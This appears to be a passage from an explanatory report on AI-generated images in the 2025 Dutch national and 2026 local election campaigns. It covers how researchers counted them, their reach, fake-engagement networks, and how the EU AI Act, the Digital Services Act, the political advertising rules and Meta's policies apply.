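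The College van onderzoek integriteit (2025) counted the failure of Thierry Baudet, the leader of Forum for Democracy, to cooperate against him when it recommended a sanction, and the House suspended him for two weeks in July 2025. But his case was about unregistered outside positions, which the College could look up in public records. It had no comparable record of who ran the anonymous Facebook page.

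If the College had found a breach and recommended a sanction, Boon's fellow MPs would have decided whether to impose it. In December 2023 the House approved a package that included a reprimand and a seven-day suspension from debates, but not from votes. All the PVV's members except Martin Bosma voted against it, according to the Tweede Kamer (2023). D66, the VVD, GroenLinks-PvdA and the CDA supported it, and those four parties won 86 of the 150 seats in 2025. A sanction against Boon would probably have passed if they had voted the same way.

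## What campaign monitoring showed about AI images, and the Dutch debate over rules

Researchers found 845 posts with AI-generated images or video in the 2025 campaign, about 1.3% of the political posts they collected. The PVV posted more of them than any other party. Most were not labelled as AI-generated, and the EU law that now requires people to disclose deepfakes did not yet apply. An AI label would not have told voters who ran the Facebook page.

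### How the researchers counted

The main count comes from the CampAIgn Tracker, a project led by Fabio Votta, a political communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam. His team listed 3,448 accounts belonging to parties, candidates, commentators, influencers and meme pages. It collected their public posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X from 17 September to 29 October 2025, more than 65,000 in all. The HEIO Consortium, whose five partners included the university, published the method and the final figures.

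The team ran every image and video still through SightEngine, software that estimates the likelihood that an image is AI-generated. Research assistants then checked everything that scored above 0.1. This low threshold meant checking many ordinary photographs but missing fewer AI images. The total of 845 is probably still too low, because the assistants would have rejected any fake that looked real to them.

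*The Netherlands Early Parliamentary Elections 29 October 2025* (2026), by ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, gives a share of 1.34% for the period up to 18 October. That figure comes from the same tracker as the final one, so it is not independent confirmation. The *Dutch elections report* by INACH, a network of organisations against online hate, used keyword searches and manual reading instead, and also noted more AI-generated images.

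HEIO wrote of an "enormous growth" in AI content, but it had no earlier Dutch count made the same way. It compared its total with the 78 deepfakes the magazine Wired had documented in elections worldwide in 2024. Wired counted only deepfakes, while HEIO's total covered any AI-made picture, including decorative landscapes. AI images very likely became more common, since the tools had become cheaper and better, but the two counts are too different to measure the increase.

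HEIO also found that the images became more extreme as the campaign went on. Its examples include AI videos of violence against migrants, Timmermans and his party colleague Jesse Klaver. It did not publish a scale of extremity or a weekly count, so this finding depends on the judgment of researchers who had viewed a great many of the images.

### Who used AI, and whether they meant to deceive

ODIHR found that the PVV posted the most AI images among party accounts, and that right-wing accounts posted the most among those outside the parties. HEIO found high rates of use among small parties, which may have lacked money for photographers and designers. Far-right parties and parody accounts also used AI heavily, often to shock people. Large established parties were more cautious, probably because they had more to lose from a scandal.

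About half of the AI images were used like stock photographs, to show volunteers, landscapes or people in the background. The other half were meant to persuade, and far-right accounts often used racist images for this. Migration was a prominent theme. Some images showed an idealised past of windmills and traditional dress, and others showed cities ruined by crime.

The researchers recorded who appeared in each picture, its theme, its tone and whether it had a label. They did not record whether the person posting it meant to deceive, which would be hard to judge from a post alone. In October, the team published a post titled *The Deepfake era is here (sort of)* (CampAIgn Tracker, 2025).

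Only 32% of the AI posts had a label, usually added by the platform. A missing label is weak evidence of an intention to deceive. A local party that doesn't label an AI picture of a windmill is probably not trying to deceive anyone, but someone who posts a realistic AI image of an arrest without a label may well be.

### Did AI make posts more popular?

On Facebook, the median AI post received about 23 times as much engagement as the median post without AI. On TikTok, posts without AI did better. HEIO found no significant difference on Instagram or X.

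The effect appeared only on Facebook, so a general preference for AI images probably doesn't explain it. It may be largely due to the page that reporters linked to Boon and Crijns, which posted many AI images to an audience it had built over years. HEIO attributed the PVV's advantage to that page. It evidently counted the page as part of the PVV, so this result also depends on whether the reporters identified the administrators correctly. A better test would compare posts with and without AI from the same account.

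### A hit song and 23,000 suspicious accounts

The most popular piece of AI content may have been the song "Wij zeggen nee, nee, nee tegen een AZC" ("We say no, no, no to an asylum centre"), which reached number two on Spotify's Dutch Top 50. It had more than a million streams in 13 days and appeared in over 2,500 TikTok videos by the end of October. Justice for Prosperity, a Dutch foundation that took part in HEIO, identified the person behind the artist name "JW Broken Veteran" but did not publish the person's name. It found no extremist ties and no sign that a foreigner ran the account.

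The songs disappeared from Spotify and YouTube on 12 November but were back within days. HEIO concluded that the distributor, DistroKid, had removed the artist's account. AI helped one person reach a very large audience with a political message, but people could enjoy the song without mistaking it for something else.

HEIO also found around 23,000 accounts from Vietnam that liked posts on Timmermans's own Facebook page for about a month. It traced them to a Vietnamese company that sells fake engagement. The Dutch summary describes the accounts as bought, but HEIO did not identify a buyer. The buyer might have been an overeager supporter, a marketing contractor, or an opponent who wanted to embarrass Timmermans. There is no public evidence that Timmermans or GroenLinks-PvdA bought the likes.

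HEIO and journalists from RTL found 550 accounts in Nigeria, Ghana and Ivory Coast that reposted Dutch political content on X, mostly far-right or polarising posts. HEIO raised the possibility of Russian funding but could not establish it. Its conclusion that "foreign actors" tried to interfere goes further than its evidence, because Dutch customers can also buy likes from Vietnam.

### The local elections of March 2026

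The tracker's team also followed the next campaign in 30 municipalities and found 192 posts with AI visuals in the first ten days, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026). The PVV again produced the most. PVV candidates posted 37 of the 46 AI items found in Lelystad.

The share without a label was 90%, compared with 68% in the national campaign. Labelling may not have become rarer, because the two figures cover different accounts and the newer one covers only the start of a campaign. But the publicity about the Timmermans images had clearly not led most campaigners to add labels.

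Justice for Prosperity investigated the same elections in a report that later reached parliament. Four days before the vote, accounts on several platforms posted an identical message about Wilders within minutes of each other. The foundation traced it to the Telegram channel of Amir Tsarfati, a former Israeli army major with more than 600,000 subscribers, though he did not necessarily organise the accounts that copied it. The foundation could not establish whether the accounts that spread it in Dutch wanted to help the PVV.

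The foundation also tracked the spread of a fake video in the style of the news site Politico from Germany into Dutch Telegram groups. It falsely claimed that the German chancellor would admit 400,000 Palestinian refugees, and one post about it on X had over three million views. The video had features of a known Russian disinformation operation. The foundation found no evidence of large-scale or decisive influence on the election result.

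### What this kind of monitoring misses

The tracker collected only public posts from accounts on its list. It did not cover what people forwarded in closed Facebook groups or on WhatsApp, which about 75% of Dutch people use. It would also miss an anonymous page that nobody had thought to add.

When a page is deleted, researchers keep the posts they have already collected but can't go back for older ones. The handcuffs picture, for example, is older than the tracker's data. Meta may still have records of it, but the company was slow to give researchers access even to its advertising data, which is less sensitive. HEIO applied for that access on 28 August 2025 and received it on 5 November, a week after the election.

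None of these studies measured how the images affected voters. Likes and comments show that people reacted, but the Vietnamese accounts show that not every like comes from a voter. HEIO wrote that the online environment "demonstrably" contributed to political violence, but conceded in the same passage that direct causation is difficult to prove.

### The arguments over new rules

HEIO wants compulsory labels for AI content, especially political content, and wants tools such as Sora to watermark their output. It would make platforms legally liable for allowing unlabelled political content made with AI. It also wants investigators to be able to trace a video to the prompt that produced it. Prompts were some of the best evidence in the Boon case. But a tracing system would also expose ordinary satirists, so it would need strict limits on who could use it.

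Pieter van Boheemen, director of Post-X Society, which coordinates HEIO, wants the government to do more of the monitoring. In DutchNews.nl's *Online manipulation is a threat to March local elections* (2026), he called it "crazy" that private organisations were doing this work. ODIHR noted that no Dutch institution had an explicit mandate to oversee online campaigning.

Party pledges would be a milder approach. A code of conduct already existed for the 2024 European Parliament elections, but DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) documented many AI images in that campaign. One, promoting a website of France's Rassemblement National, showed a soldier with a rifle in front of an EU flag. A pledge restricts nobody's speech, and voters can hold a party leader to it. But it does little if the leader won't discipline anyone, and it can't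 bind an anonymous page with no stated connection to a party.

Opponents of new rules worry about free expression. One speaker quoted by DutchNews.nl during the 2025 campaign said that restricting internet freedom would be "far worse" than foreign influence. The same concern applies to AI images, though the remark was not about them. Crude and unfair pictures of politicians are an old form of political speech, and a government that decides which ones are misleading will sometimes judge its own critics. Prosecutors showed similar caution when they dropped the case over Wilders's picture of two women.

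Labels would restrict speech much less than a ban, but they help only people who would otherwise be fooled. Supporters of stricter rules often cite how bad people are at spotting fakes. In a test by the company iProov, only 0.1% of people got every item right. IO+'s *Deepfakes*, which covers what the Netherlands could learn from Denmark, reports this as the share who could tell real images from fake ones. That makes the problem sound worse than it is, because many more people could have recognised some of the fakes.

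A video from Ireland is a stronger argument for labels. Just before the Irish presidential election, a doctored clip showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, according to The Week's *Believe it when AI see it*. A voter who believed it might have stayed home, and a clear label would have removed most of that danger. A label on the handcuffs image would have helped anyone who thought the arrest was real, but it would have done little about commenters who knew the picture was fake and still wanted Timmermans dead.

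There is also a good argument that AI was not the main problem. If two MPs had anonymously paid a cartoonist for similar pictures and left up death threats in the comments, most of the objections would be the same. AI made the pictures easy to produce, but voters had more reason to want to know who ran the page than which software it used. The House could require its members to register any political pages they run, as they already do with outside jobs. This rule would be narrower than a general ban on AI images and would not affect citizens who post anonymously.

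### How the existing rules fit the case

Five sets of rules might have applied to the page:

| Rules | In force in October 2025? | Did they cover unpaid posts by an anonymous page? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duty to disclose deepfakes | No | They would have, unless the user was acting privately | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU political advertising rules | Yes, from 10 October | Mostly not | Still in force |
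| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes, through duties on Facebook | Still in force |
| Interior ministry's flagging of posts | Yes | Only if they endangered the voting process | No known change in scope |
| Facebook's own policies | Yes | Yes | Meta still sets and enforces them |

The EU AI Act requires "deployers" to disclose deepfakes. Deployers are people or organisations that use an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that it is unclear how this applies to individual creators. An MP who made images to help his party would struggle to argue that the use was personal and non-professional, but an ordinary supporter could make that argument. The authorities would therefore need to know who ran an anonymous page before they could be sure that the duty applied.

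The handcuffs picture would probably count as a deepfake under the Act, whose definition also covers existing places. Drimble's *Van Hooipolder tot PVV-ophef* (2026) describes a more recent Dutch image of lorries jammed bumper to bumper on a street in Geertruidenberg, a scene that never happened. The image shows no politician, but it could still be a deepfake of a real place. Even for satire, the Act requires a disclosure, though one that doesn't spoil the work.

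A separate duty requires makers of AI tools to mark their output in a form that computers can read. Tools on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Facebook could use such marks to label images even when the person posting them doesn't disclose that they are AI-generated. Enforcement in the Netherlands is less certain, because the government opened a consultation on a bill to organise supervision only in April 2026, according to SAIG's *Artikel 50 transparantieverplichtingen chatbots deepfakes*.

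The EU's political advertising rules require sponsors to identify themselves, but they exempt platforms that carry a message without being paid for it, and there are no reports that the page bought advertising. Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, four days before the rules took effect. This may have helped the page, because its rivals could no longer buy the kind of attention it was getting for free.

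Meta also enforced its ban on political advertisements poorly. During the 2026 local campaign, Justice for Prosperity found at least 517 of them on Facebook and Instagram, with a combined reach of more than 1.7 million. Meta removed 80. More than half of all the advertisements found came from pages registered with Meta as political parties, so the company should have found them easily.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to respond when users report illegal content, and it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to democratic debate. It does not define what is illegal. Wezenbeek, a European Commission official, explained in the Staten-Generaal's *Ongecorrigeerd verslag van de vergadering van de commissie voor Digitalisering* (2025) that a platform must respond to a report but does not always have to remove the post. Wezenbeek also said platforms would do well to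 label AI content during elections.

The law was more useful against the death threats than against the pictures, because a threat can be illegal whether or not AI is involved. HEIO says that Meta did nothing about the page when users reported it, and that platforms removed none of the content its partners reported through the ordinary channels, though it doesn't say how many reports there were. It had a much better experience with a fast-track system for a small group of organisations, but confidentiality rules prevented it from publishing the results. HEIO called the Dutch regulator, the ACM, powerless without formal complaints. The Commission and the regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters, are mainly responsible for supervising Facebook.

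Large platforms give priority to posts that the Dutch interior ministry flags. ODIHR links this flagger status to the Digital Services Act, but the ministry says in *Inzet Verkiezingen Flagger Status BZK Tweede Kamerverkiezing 2025* that it has a different origin. The ministry used the status twice in the campaign, once with X and once with Meta. Both times it flagged posts that told people to fill in the boxes of two candidates, which could have made their votes invalid. The ministry doesn't monitor social media and can't order a platform to remove anything. The images of Timmermans were outside its remit because they didn't mislead anyone about how to vote. Widening that remit would be risky, since a minister's officials would then be asking platforms to review attacks on politicians.

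Meta's rules for Facebook already prohibited threats of violence and dehumanising attacks on migrants, whoever ran the page and whatever tools they used. Its labelling rules were weaker. Meta asked users to disclose realistic AI video and audio, but not still pictures like the one of Timmermans in handcuffs.

A German case had already shown how the rules on hatred could apply to AI images. The Irish Examiner's *How the far right is weaponising AI-generated content in Europe* reported that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, had taken up an AI-generated anti-immigrant picture on Facebook. In April 2025 a majority of the board decided that Meta should remove it. Meta could have applied the same reasoning to some of the Dutch page's pictures of migrants that summer, without a new law or knowing who ran the page.
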